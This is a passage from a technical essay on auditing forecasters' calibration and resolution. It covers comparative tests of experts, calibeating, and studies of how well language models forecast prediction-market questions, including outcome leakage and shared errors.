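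The line's advantage is that it has little freedom to fit noise. The table gives the expected resolution under each method for a forecaster who draws numbers at random, if every event has a 30% chance.

| Method | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast its own group | 0.208 | 0.210 |
| Ten equal bins, uncorrected | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| Isotonic recalibration | 0.009 | 0.0014 |
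| Straight line | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The straight line also let Dimitriadis and Puke develop tests of whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. These tests are complicated by the fact that an estimate behaves differently when the true value is zero, because it can then err only upwards. Their test therefore declares two forecasters' discrimination different only if the gap is too large to attribute to chance and at least one of them clearly has some discrimination. In simulations of forecasts of averages, with 500 forecasts in each record, false alarms stayed at or below the intended rate. When the forecasters differed only in calibration or only in discrimination, the matching test detected the difference more often than a test of their overall scores.

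They applied the tests to two surveys that forecast American inflation a year ahead, one of professional forecasters and the other, run by the University of Michigan, of randomly selected consumers. Over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020, the professionals had a better average score, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.284). The two groups were about equally well calibrated. The professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037), and the consumers' discrimination was not significantly different from zero.

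This evidence is modest, because the p-value of 0.037 is not far below the usual threshold and the period excludes the high inflation after the pandemic. But the result is what one would expect of people who follow the economy for a living, and comparisons of overall scores had not shown it.

Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the professionals' forecasts of inflation and economic growth. But their forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter, because their resolution was lower.

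### ROC and Murphy curves

A single resolution figure doesn't show where a forecaster distinguishes cases well or poorly. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend plotting two more curves alongside the recalibration curve.

To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the auditor converts the forecasts into yes-or-no predictions at every possible threshold and plots the share of events correctly predicted against the share of non-events wrongly predicted as events. If the auditor counts only the candid forecaster's 90% forecasts as "yes", she predicts 60% of the events and raises false alarms on 3% of the non-events. If the auditor also counts her 30% forecasts, she predicts 80% of the events and raises false alarms on 23% of the non-events. Changing the probabilities assigned to the groups doesn't change the curve as long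 as the groups stay in the same order, so the overconfident and shrunk forecasters have the same curve as she does. The curve for the blunted forecaster who pools the 90% and 30% groups at 60% lacks the first of these points, because no threshold can separate the two groups.

Murphy curves show how much users lose if they act on the forecasts as stated. A user with threshold θ acts whenever the forecast probability is above θ. The loss is 2θ for a false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for a missed event, so missed events are worse for users with thresholds below 1/2. The curve plots the average loss at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is never above a rival's, and is lower somewhere, does at least as well under every proper scoring rule.

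The candid and pooled forecasters' Murphy curves are identical at thresholds below 30% and above 90%. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% would lose nothing from the pooling. Between 30% and 90%, the pooled curve is higher. For example, the pooled forecasts never reach 70%, so a user with that threshold never acts, and their average loss is 0.18 instead of the 0.10 they would have with the candid forecasts. The drop in RES from 0.096 to 0.060 measures the overall loss from pooling but doesn't show which users bear it.

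When scores rank forecasters differently, the curves can also settle the order or show that it can't be settled. In forecasts of solar flares a day ahead, the Brier score ranked a Korean agency ahead of Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 to 0.193. The log score reversed the order because the Korean agency had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. The American weather agency NOAA had a Brier score of 0.144, and its Murphy curve was below the Korean agency's, so any user would have done better with NOAA's forecasts than with the Korean agency's.

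### What mixed questions do to resolution

A forecaster can get resolution from knowing very little if the question set mixes topics with different base rates. Suppose half the questions ask whether a government will fall within a month, and 10% of those events happen. The other half ask whether a share price will rise, and 50% of those happen. The overall base rate is 30%. A forecaster who says 10% to every question of the first type and 50% to every question of the second can't distinguish one government or one share from another, but he has a RES of

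0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

That is more than 40% of the candid forecaster's 0.096. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and his Brier score is 0.17, which looks respectable compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast.

The auditor can remove this advantage by using each topic's base rate as the reference forecast. The reference then also scores 0.17, and the forecaster who knows only the topics has no resolution beyond it. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% on every government question but split the share questions into two equal groups with 80% and 20% chances. Her ordinary RES is 0.085, of which 0.045 is beyond the topics. To calculate RES beyond the topics properly, the auditor should recalibrate within each topic, because the same stated probability may match different event frequencies in different topics.

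The topics have to be broad enough to limit how much luck inflates their resolution. If an auditor split 100 questions, each with a 30% chance, into 20 topics, the topic base rates would have an expected resolution of 19 × 0.21/100 = 0.04 from luck alone. The reference would then look as informative as the real topics in the example above, and the auditor would unfairly mark down forecasters for not knowing the outcomes in advance. Using topic base rates from earlier questions avoids this problem, provided the rates have not shifted.

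Repeated forecasts cause a different distortion. In the intelligence-agency tournament that Merkle and Hartman studied, forecasters could update their answers daily, and some questions closed within a week while others stayed open for months. If every daily forecast counted equally, a question open for 140 days would have 20 times the influence of one open for seven. Merkle and Hartman therefore divide each question's weight evenly among its days, and use sums of weights instead of counts to compute each group's size and event frequency.

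The weights can change the assessment of calibration as well as resolution. Wüthrich (2026) makes this point about insurance in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, where an average over policies can differ from an average over years of cover. If customers with longer policies also make more claims per year, a premium based on the average policy will be too low to cover the losses. Similarly, a forecaster could be calibrated when every question counts equally but miscalibrated when every day does. Daily forecasts also lengthen the record less than they seem to, because all 140 forecasts on one question share a single outcome.

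### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on what the auditor wants to detect. Finding that a forecaster has some resolution takes relatively few. With a base rate of 30%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a true RES of 0.01 after about 130 independent questions. The same test would need only about a dozen to detect a RES as high as the candid forecaster's.

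Comparing a good forecaster with a good reference takes longer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, estimate how many questions an auditor would need to show that an AI forecaster beats the prices on a prediction market. If the market price is m, the forecast is p and the outcome is y, the forecaster's advantage on one question is

(m − y)² − (p − y)².

If the event's true chance is q, the variance of this advantage is 4q(1 − q)(m − p)², so forecasts further from the price make the comparison noisier. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the number of questions needed is about 6.18 times this variance divided by the square of the average advantage. If every event has a 50% chance and every forecast is 15 percentage points from the price, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes 348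 questions, and detecting 0.01 takes 1,392.

Assuming that every event is a coin toss overstates the number of questions needed, because few markets are that uncertain. If every event had a true chance of 10% or 90%, 125 questions would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.02. Using a one-sided test and treating questions as independent both lower the number. A two-sided test, which also allows for the forecaster being worse than the market, needs about 440 questions. Questions about the same election or share index are not independent, and if the advantages within each batch of seven questions had a correlation of 0.1, the requirement would rise from 348 to about 560.

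The fixed 15-point gap is harder to defend. If a forecaster takes the price into account and is calibrated, its expected advantage is the average squared distance between its forecasts and the price. At 15 points that is 0.0225, so an advantage of 0.02 means that nearly all of its disagreement with the market is justified. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same gap for an advantage of 0.05 and get 56 questions. A calibrated forecaster would have to be about 22 points from the price to have that advantage, so the auditor would need about 124 questions. For an advantage of 0.01, a 10-point gap would be enough, and the number of questions would fall from 1,392 to about 620.

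So a few hundred questions is a reasonable target for detecting an advantage of 0.02, but 350 is not a precise threshold. On the original assumptions, Metaculus's spring comparison of bots and Pros, with 99 questions, could reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.037 or more.

*Foresight Arena* gives conflicting accounts of whether it tested these calculations on real forecasts. Its introduction describes the results as coming from a live system, but according to its results section, they come from a simulation and the AI model names are placeholders. The sample-size formula doesn't depend on which account is correct, but the leaderboard is not evidence of how well any real model forecasts.

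The simulation illustrates how little 350 questions can show about small differences between forecasters. Three simulated forecasters beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant. With ten bins, the random forecaster had a RES of 0.009, while the formula for a forecaster with no information gives an expected value of 0.006. The forecaster with the highest resolution had a RES only 0.007 above the market's, about as much as the random forecaster got by luck.

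## How much resolution should an auditor expect?

Suppose an auditor measures a system's resolution on 1,000 questions with a base rate of 30% and gets a RES of 0.02. The maximum possible RES is UNC, which is 0.21 here. The low score could mean that the system forecast badly, or that the events were mostly down to chance and no forecaster could have scored much higher. The auditor can't tell which from the outcomes alone, but rival forecasts can help.

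### The unknown ceiling

Imagine an ideal forecaster who used all the information that existed when the auditor asked the questions, and who gave each event its chance q on that information. Her average Brier score would be close to the average of q(1 − q), so the highest resolution anyone could expect is about

UNC − average of q(1 − q).

The auditor can calculate UNC from the outcomes but usually cannot find the second term. For example, three sets of 1,000 questions could have identical lists of outcomes, with 300 events happening in each, but different ceilings. In the first set, every event had a 30% chance, so the ceiling is about zero. In the second, the chances were those the candid forecaster gave (90%, 30% and 10%), so the ceiling is about 0.096. In the third, 300 events were certain and 700 were impossible, so the ceiling is 0.21.

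Coin tosses are an exception because an auditor can examine the coin, learn the chances, and conclude that nobody can have real resolution on tosses of a fair coin. For elections and wars, an auditor has nothing comparable to examine.

The ceiling on resolution depends on what a forecaster can know, so it is higher for a vote forecast the day before than for the same vote forecast a year ahead. An auditor should therefore fix the forecast date and the permitted sources before comparing forecasters.

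The auditor can still put a lower limit on the ceiling. If a forecaster with the same information had a RES of 0.07, and luck can't explain it, the ceiling is at least 0.07. Poor scores can't set an upper limit in the same way. If 50 forecasters all score poorly, the events may be unpredictable, or all 50 may have missed the same thing.

### What each reference forecast proves

The base rate is the lowest benchmark. A system that improves on it has some information, though if the set of questions mixes topics, that information may only be about which topics have high base rates. If it does no better, the system may lack information, its forecasts may be blunted, or the events may be unpredictable.

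A market price is a more demanding reference. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents roughly corresponds to a 70% chance. If the price has more resolution than the system, the system's forecasts didn't use some of the public information available. If their resolution is equal, the system may have used as much information as the traders did, or it may have copied the price, as GPT-4.5 nearly did on ForecastBench's market questions. The auditor should use the price at the time of the forecast, because a later price reflects later news.

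Human crowds can provide a reference where no market exists. If the people haven't seen the system's forecasts, the system can't have influenced their answers. But a crowd's average can understate what its members collectively know. Suppose two people forecast the same 1,000 questions, with a base rate of 50%. Each gives a 70% forecast on half the questions and a 30% forecast on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they rely on separate evidence.

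| Their forecasts | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% | 290 | 245 | 84% |
| They disagree | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| Both say 30% | 290 | 45 | 16% |

Each person has a RES of 0.04. Their average forecast is 70%, 50% or 30%, and grouping events by that average gives a RES of 0.069. Yet events with an average forecast of 70% happened 84% of the time, because two separate pieces of evidence support a stronger conclusion than either does alone. An auditor who used the average as published would give the crowd a Brier score of 0.193. Recalibrating the average first would improve the score to 0.181 and provide a fairer reference.

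A human crowd's forecasts can't show how much more could have been predicted than people were able to predict. Another AI system's forecasts might, so such a system is the most useful reference when the audited system may already exceed human forecasters. It is also cheap to run on the same questions at the same time. The auditor should choose the reference system before the outcomes are known. The best of several hundred candidates will look good partly through luck, so choosing it afterwards would set the floor for resolution too high.

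### The added-information test

Comparing two resolution figures can miss information that the audited forecaster left out, because a rival may be worse overall but better on some questions. The added-information test checks whether the rival's forecasts still help predict outcomes after accounting for the audited forecasts.

The blunted forecaster who pooled her 90% and 30% groups said 60% to 400 questions, of which 240 happened, and 10% to the other 600. A hypothetical rival says 75% to 200 of her 60% questions and about 19% to the remaining 800 in the set. His forecasts are calibrated, but his RES is only 0.051, compared with her 0.060.

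The auditor splits the 400 questions that the forecaster put at 60% into two halves, according to the rival's forecasts. If his forecasts added no information to hers, about 60% of the events in each half would happen. But 150 of the 200 events that he put at 75% happened (75%), and only 90 of the other 200 did (45%), so her forecasts left out information that his contained. The gap is more than six times its standard error, which measures how much it typically varies by chance. With only 40 questions, the same gap would be about twice its standard error, and the auditor would have much weaker evidence.

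If the forecasters use too many different numbers for this, the auditor can use a regression. Let p be the audited forecast, r the rival's and y the outcome. The auditor finds the number w that makes

p + w(r − p)

the best predictor of y. If w is zero, the rival adds nothing by this measure. If it is 1, the auditor should ignore the audited forecast and use the rival's. The best value is the average of (y − p)(r − p) divided by the average of (r − p)². Here it is 0.39, and the blend improves her Brier score from 0.150 to 0.143. Splitting the groups improves it slightly more, to 0.141, because the split isn't limited to a single weight for all questions.

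The auditor should recalibrate the audited forecasts before running the regression. Otherwise, a rival who sorts the questions the same way could appear to add information when his probabilities are only better calibrated.

Swapping the two forecasters shows what the audited system contributes. Splitting the questions by both sets of forecasts gives a RES of 0.069, which is 0.009 more than hers alone and 0.018 more than his, so each set contains information the other lacks. A system that copied the market price would add nothing in a swapped comparison against that price.

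A positive result doesn't show why the information is missing. The blunted forecaster privately knew more than her rival about the pooled questions, but a forecaster who had never been able to tell them apart would get the same result. A negative result doesn't rule out missing information, since a rival who forecasts 30% for every question adds nothing to anyone's forecasts.

### Cross-calibration

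A single forecaster that knows nothing can pass almost any test of its record, but the theorems showing this no longer hold in the same form when an informed rival is present. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test similar to the split above. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and each day every expert names an interval for the chance of the event. The tester groups the days by the combination of intervals the experts named. An expert passes only if the event's frequency matches his interval in every combination that keeps recurring.

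If one expert repeatedly says that unemployment has a 40% chance of rising while another says 30%, the frequency on those days can't match both, so at least one of them must fail the calibration test. An expert who knows the true probabilities will still pass, because the other experts' forecasts can't change how often events with a true chance of 40% happen.

An uninformed expert can pass alongside an informed one only if their intervals are the same or adjacent on all but a limited number of days. Feinberg and Stewart prove that the uninformed expert will fail, whatever strategy he uses, for all but a topologically small set of true processes. This set is made up of pieces such that, for any process in a piece and any event that a tester could check in finite time, some process outside that piece gives the event the same probability. The processes in the set could still be likely to occur.

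The test can also catch pooling. If an auditor looks at the blunted forecaster alone, her 60% group is perfectly calibrated. If the auditor compares her with a candid forecaster who has the same information, the group splits into 200 questions where the candid forecaster said 90% and 200 where he said 30%. The events in each half happened at the rate he gave, so the blunted forecaster fails and the candid one passes.

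The number of combinations is a practical problem. Ten intervals and three forecasters give 1,000, so an audit of 1,000 questions would average one question per combination.

### Comparing likelihoods

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, compare experts without splitting the record. As Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe the test, it multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and ranks higher the expert with the larger product. This is the same as comparing total log scores.

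Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day. An informed expert says 70% and an uninformed one says 50%. Each expert's score is the product of the probabilities he gave to what happened each day. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of the informed expert's score to the other's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the ratio is about 3,700. If the uninformed expert had said 69%, the ratio would typically be only about 1.3 after 1,000 days, but then his forecasts would be nearly right. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove more generally that either the test identifies the informed expert or the uninformed expert's forecasts end up close to the informed one's. They can make the test as reliable as they like in a fixed, finite time, and the experts don't have to say what they would have forecast if events had gone differently.

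Kavaler and Smorodinsky found a weakness in both the likelihood test and cross-calibration. Suppose an informed expert gives an event on the first day a 90% chance, his rival gives it 100%, and their forecasts agree from then on. If the event happens, as it will nine times out of ten, the likelihood test permanently ranks the rival higher, even though the true chance was 90%. Cross-calibration doesn't count disagreements that don't recur. If one expert is certain the first day will be dry, another is certain it will be wet, and both correctly predict rain every day afterwards, both pass, although the first day proved one of them wrong.

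Their own test identifies a winner only if the likelihood ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. They show that no test can always identify the informed expert without sometimes identifying the wrong one, because two experts can disagree too little for any record to show which one is informed.

The winner of a likelihood comparison may also have no resolution. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. The finite version of their test multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, then ranks the forecasters by their shares of the two products' total. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's share is over 99%. Yet both forecasters are wrong about the chance of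 rain, and neither changes its forecast from day to day. An auditor interested in resolution learns more from a likelihood comparison after recalibrating the forecasts.

### When neither expert is informed

These comparisons work much less well if both experts are uninformed. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) extended their single-expert results to this case in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. According to Barreras and Riascos's summary in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2016), two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has infinitely many outcomes. This doesn't contradict Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who assume that one expert is informed. An auditor who can't make that assumption learns less from seeing both systems pass.

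Feinberg and Stewart offer a partial defence with a stricter cross-calibration test, which requires the event frequency to lie inside the stated interval, not on its edge. Two uninformed experts have no chance of both passing, except on a small set of outcome sequences. But the test can also fail an informed expert who gives the right interval, for example when two intervals meet at 30% and the true chance is exactly 30%. The working-paper version of *Testing Multiple Forecasters* adds that uninformed experts can jointly manipulate tests that allow precise predictions.

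Barreras and Riascos propose a contract instead of a test. It pays each expert his rival's Brier score minus his own, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to gain at least the bonus, because nobody can have a better expected score than he does. An uninformed expert who thinks the true chance could be 30% or 70% risks a loss before the bonus, whatever he forecasts. If he says 50% and his rival knows the true chance, he expects to lose 0.04 before the bonus. Choosing his forecast at random would not improve his worst case, so if he plans for the worst, he should refuse the contract when the bonus is below 0.04.

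That reasoning assumes he doesn't know whether the rival is informed. Barreras and Riascos note that two uninformed experts who give identical forecasts are always paid, since their scores cancel and each keeps the bonus. People would probably have to arrange identical forecasts in advance, but AI systems with similar training could produce them without coordinating.

### Calibeating

A fair comparison of two systems' resolution should remove miscalibration. Replacing each forecast with the event frequency in its group does this in hindsight, and Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do nearly as well in real time. On each question, the forecaster replaces the audited system's forecast with how often the event happened on earlier questions where the system gave the same number. Foster and Hart call this calibeating because it beats the system's Brier score by about the system's calibration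 error, REL.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of events because the cost of learning the frequencies grows slowly. The first few replacements for each number may be poor. But on the i-th use of a number, relying on the average of earlier outcomes costs only 1/i of that day's squared error, compared with knowing the final average. Those costs add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like a logarithm. If the system uses K different numbers on t questions, the average cost is therefore at most

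K(ln t + 1)/t.

Foster and Hart cut this limit to a quarter by starting each group with an imaginary outcome of one half. For the shrunk forecaster, who used three numbers on 1,000 questions, the limit is then 0.006. Her Brier score was 0.138 and her REL was 0.024, so the replacement forecasts would score no worse than 0.120, whatever order the events came in.

Like any recalibration, calibeating can't undo pooling. To separate the blunted forecaster's 60% questions, the auditor needs somebody else's forecasts.

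### Building a combined reference

The same procedure works with several forecasters. The auditor looks up the combination of their forecasts and uses how often events happened when that combination came up before. Splitting groups never raises the refinement score, so in the long run the combined forecast is at least as good as the best of the forecasters after recalibration, and it can be much better. For the two people with separate evidence, its Brier score approaches 0.181, compared with 0.21 for either person alone.

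With many forecasters, there are again too many combinations to learn from. Five systems that use ten numbers each can produce 100,000 combinations, far too many for 1,000 questions. Foster and Hart give more complicated methods with smaller errors, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improves on them. Its method calibeats each forecaster separately, then combines the results with a standard procedure that learns from past scores which forecasters to follow. The limit on the total extra loss grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, so going from ten forecasters to 100 adds no more to the limit than going from one to ten. The paper also proves that, in general, no method can have a limit that grows more slowly.

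The method of Chen and colleagues guarantees only that it will match the best single forecaster after recalibration, not that it will find everything the forecasters know between them. For the two people with separate evidence, it guarantees only about 0.21. An auditor with few rivals and many questions should therefore use combinations, while one with many rivals will usually have to accept the weaker guarantee.

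The choice of score can matter here too. The September 2026 version of *Proper Calibeating* gives an example of forecasts that calibeat a reference under the Brier score but not under another proper score, although both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart's solution, complete calibeating, is to match the refinement score of the groups formed by the reference and the new forecasts together. This works for every bounded proper score, and it means that someone who acts on the new forecasts loses nothing by ignoring the reference, which has nothing left to add under the added-information test. Complete calibeating is therefore a good standard for a combined reference, because an auditor who meets it has missed nothing in the rivals' forecasts.

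### Rivals with the same blind spots

All these methods depend on the forecasters disagreeing. The table shows what happens when the auditor combines the blunted forecaster, whose RES is 0.060, with different rivals.

| Rival | Rival's RES | Combined RES |
|---|---|---|
| Says 30% to everything | 0 | 0.060 |
| Says 75% or 19% | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| Also pools the 90% and 30% groups | 0.060 | 0.060 |
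| Pools the 30% and 10% groups instead | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Candid | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The third rival has all the candid forecaster's information but is less useful to the auditor than the second rival, which has much less. Both blunted forecasters give 60% on the same 400 questions, so the third rival's answers don't split those questions into smaller groups. Both forecasters pass cross-calibration, their likelihoods are equal, and the test for added information finds none.

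The fourth rival is also blunted, but in a different way. It assigns 90% to 200 questions and 15% to the rest. Where the audited forecaster assigns 60%, the rival's forecasts separate the 90% questions from the 30% ones, and an auditor with both records can recover everything that either forecaster was hiding. So the rivals don't have to be candid, as long as they don't all hide the same distinctions.

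Comparing forecasters can also reveal information hidden by random blunting. The financial platform's private forecasts were 95% or 5%, but it announced 85% or 15%, choosing between them partly at random. If a second platform followed the same policy with its own random draws, the market would be in a good state on about 94% of the days when both announced 85%, so the auditor could recover most of the information each platform had hidden.

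Systems can share reticence without their developers coordinating. If two developers each cap forecasts at 97%, an auditor can't use either system's record to separate events the system privately puts at 97% from those it puts at 99.9%. Shared ignorance has the same effect. Two systems trained on mostly English-language news may both assign 50% to a provincial election result that local reporters could predict confidently. In either case, adding more rivals of the same kind won't help, because ten copies of a forecaster sort events into the same groups as one.

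How often AI systems make the same errors has to be measured from their track records. But an auditor choosing references should value difference as well as accuracy. A simple statistical model or a group of local specialists may add more to the combined floor than another leading AI system, even if it scores worse on its own. Human crowds and market prices are useful for the same reason, but only while participants form their own views. If traders start to follow the audited system, its omissions will appear in the price too. An auditor can protect a human reference by collecting people's forecasts before they see the system's, but this does not remove gaps that people and machines already share.

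## What do the track records of AI forecasters show?

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. Without a search tool, it has to forecast later events from what it learned before then. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) measured how well models do this, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions from resolved markets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Four of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models saw only the text of each question and answered with a probability.

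About half of the questions resolved at the end of June 2025 or later. On these, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, significantly worse. Newer Claude models did not score better than older ones.

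Li and colleagues give Murphy's terms for one model, which they label only "Opus". Its later Brier score is much closer to that of Opus 4.6 (0.192) than to that of Opus 4.1 (0.183).

| Term | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from end of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| RES | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, the model was fairly well calibrated but had only about a sixth of the possible resolution. That resolution is real, because a forecaster with no information would get a RES of only about 0.001 by chance with ten groups and 1,500 questions. Li and colleagues did not compare the model with market prices or human forecasters, so their study doesn't show how predictable the events were, which makes it harder to tell whether the model missed much.

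The strongest AI forecasters search the news before they answer. Anthropic has also released newer models since Opus 4.6.

### Did the models remember the outcomes?

The earlier questions resolved before the Claude models' training cutoffs, so the models may have read what happened. Memory raises resolution just as foresight does. Suppose a model knows only the base rate of 30% for 1,000 questions but remembers how 100 of them turned out. It gives 100% or 0% to those and 30% to the rest. If 30 of the remembered events happened, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and its RES is

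0.03 × 0.7² + 0.07 × 0.3² = 0.021,

which is a tenth of the maximum. The Opus model had 21% of the possible resolution on the earlier questions and 16% on the later ones. Remembering about 6% of the earlier outcomes would be enough to explain the difference.

False memories could explain why its calibration was worse on the earlier questions. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1,300 Polymarket questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. When a model remembered the wrong outcome, its Brier score was high, even though it was less confident than when it remembered correctly.

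The evidence that Opus relied on memory is weak, though. The drop in RES from 0.048 to 0.034 is only about twice its standard error, and the two periods contain different questions. The Qwen models offer a rough control, because Li and colleagues treat both periods as later than Qwen's cutoff of October 2023. The larger Qwen model's Brier score also improved, from 0.231 to 0.210, so the later questions were probably easier. Opus 4.6's Brier score was better than the larger Qwen model's by 0.020 in the earlier period and 0.018 in the later one. If Opus 4.6 had memorized many of the earlier outcomes, its lead should have shrunk more.

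About 480 of the 1,152 questions in Sonnet 4.6's "post-cutoff" results resolved before its training cutoff of January 2026, so it could have seen their outcomes in training. Sonnet 4.5 has an earlier cutoff and could not have seen them, yet Sonnet 4.6 did no better on the questions both answered. Only 51 of Opus 4.6's later questions resolved before its cutoff.

The Claude models did relatively well on heavily traded markets before the cutoff and relatively poorly on them after it. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had memorized outcomes. But the larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, and according to the dates Li and colleagues give, it could not have memorized the outcomes in either period.

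### How outcomes leak into a test

Researchers often backtest a system by asking it about past events as if they had not yet happened, because waiting for new outcomes takes months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can reveal the answers to the system.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. One example is a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that the question was already settled in 2025. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written afterwards from news reports can also give away their answers, because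 news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even simple classifiers got over 80% of the answers right.

Search tools can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to the months before the announcement. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. The ranking of old pages can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

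A model's training data may extend past its published cutoff. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer could have been a guess, since reports of a possible visit had appeared in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safer limit.

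An auditor can't detect leaked outcomes from Murphy's terms, because a leak that clearly reveals the answer raises RES and leaves REL low, just as excellent foresight would. A system can also get high resolution by gambling on linked questions. For example, it could assume that one candidate will win an election and answer every question about the next government accordingly. In a close race, it will do very well about half the time, and a leaderboard with many entrants will tend to put the systems that guessed right at the top.

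### Shared errors

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models made large errors on the same questions. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between squared errors across questions.

| Pairs of models | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |

They interpret the rise as shared hedging, with models staying close to the base rate when they know little about an event. Hedging does produce correlated errors. If one forecaster gives every event a 25% chance and another gives every event a 35% chance, both have a larger error when an event happens than when it doesn't, so their squared errors have a correlation of exactly 1.

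But hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the event frequencies in the Opus model's groups typically differed from the base rate by about 18 percentage points. Two well-informed forecasters who used the same evidence in the same way would also have a correlation of 1. The Claude models come from one developer and probably share much of their training text. By contrast, the two people with separate evidence who each said 70% or 30% would have a correlation of zero, although they were equally accurate.

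Memory might explain why the correlations rose. If each Claude model remembered different outcomes from the earlier period, its errors there would differ from the other models' errors, and this difference would disappear on events that none of them had seen. Consistent with this, the correlation rose by about 0.2 for pairs that include a Claude model but by only 0.05 for the Qwen pair. However, a single Qwen pair is weak evidence.

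Models can also share an error because the public record is wrong. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. On 76 questions, the models scored worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. On 28 of these, no model beat the constant forecast. In one case, every published box-office forecast had overestimated a film's opening, so searching only gave the models the same mistaken consensus.

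An auditor could distinguish some of these explanations by comparing the forecasts. Models that hedge will rarely move far from the base rate, while those that share evidence will move away from it on the same questions and in the same direction.

### Models that can search

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives Murphy's terms for five models. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and the war in Gaza. In October, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for evidence, and the five models used that evidence to make their forecasts. The base rate was 29.2%, so UNC was 0.207.

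| Model | REL | RES | RES as a share of UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.085 | 41% | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 37% | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.015 | 0.067 | 32% | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.022 | 0.063 | 30% | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.026 | 0.054 | 26% | 0.179 |

Resolution accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst models. GPT-5 Mini would have ranked above GPT-5 on calibration alone, although GPT-5 was better at telling the events apart and had the better overall score.

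Part of the miscalibration came from a lean towards "yes". The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, at least 8 percentage points above the base rate, and a lean of that size produces a REL of at least 0.006. Part of the resolution may come from a simple pattern that Bosse and colleagues noticed. When a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within three months almost always resolved as "no". A forecaster who knew only that pattern would have some resolution.

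More research did not clearly raise resolution. On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5 answer several smaller questions first and gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, entirely because of better calibration. Calibration error (REL) fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Resolution (RES) also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, though that change is small enough to be due to chance.

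Leakage could have slightly helped the top model, Gemini 3 Pro. It came out near the end of 2025, when many of the questions had already resolved, so its release date doesn't rule out leakage. The model also helped decide how the questions resolved, and a human check found errors in 4 of 100 resolutions. If it made the same mistake as a forecaster and as a judge, its score would be too high.

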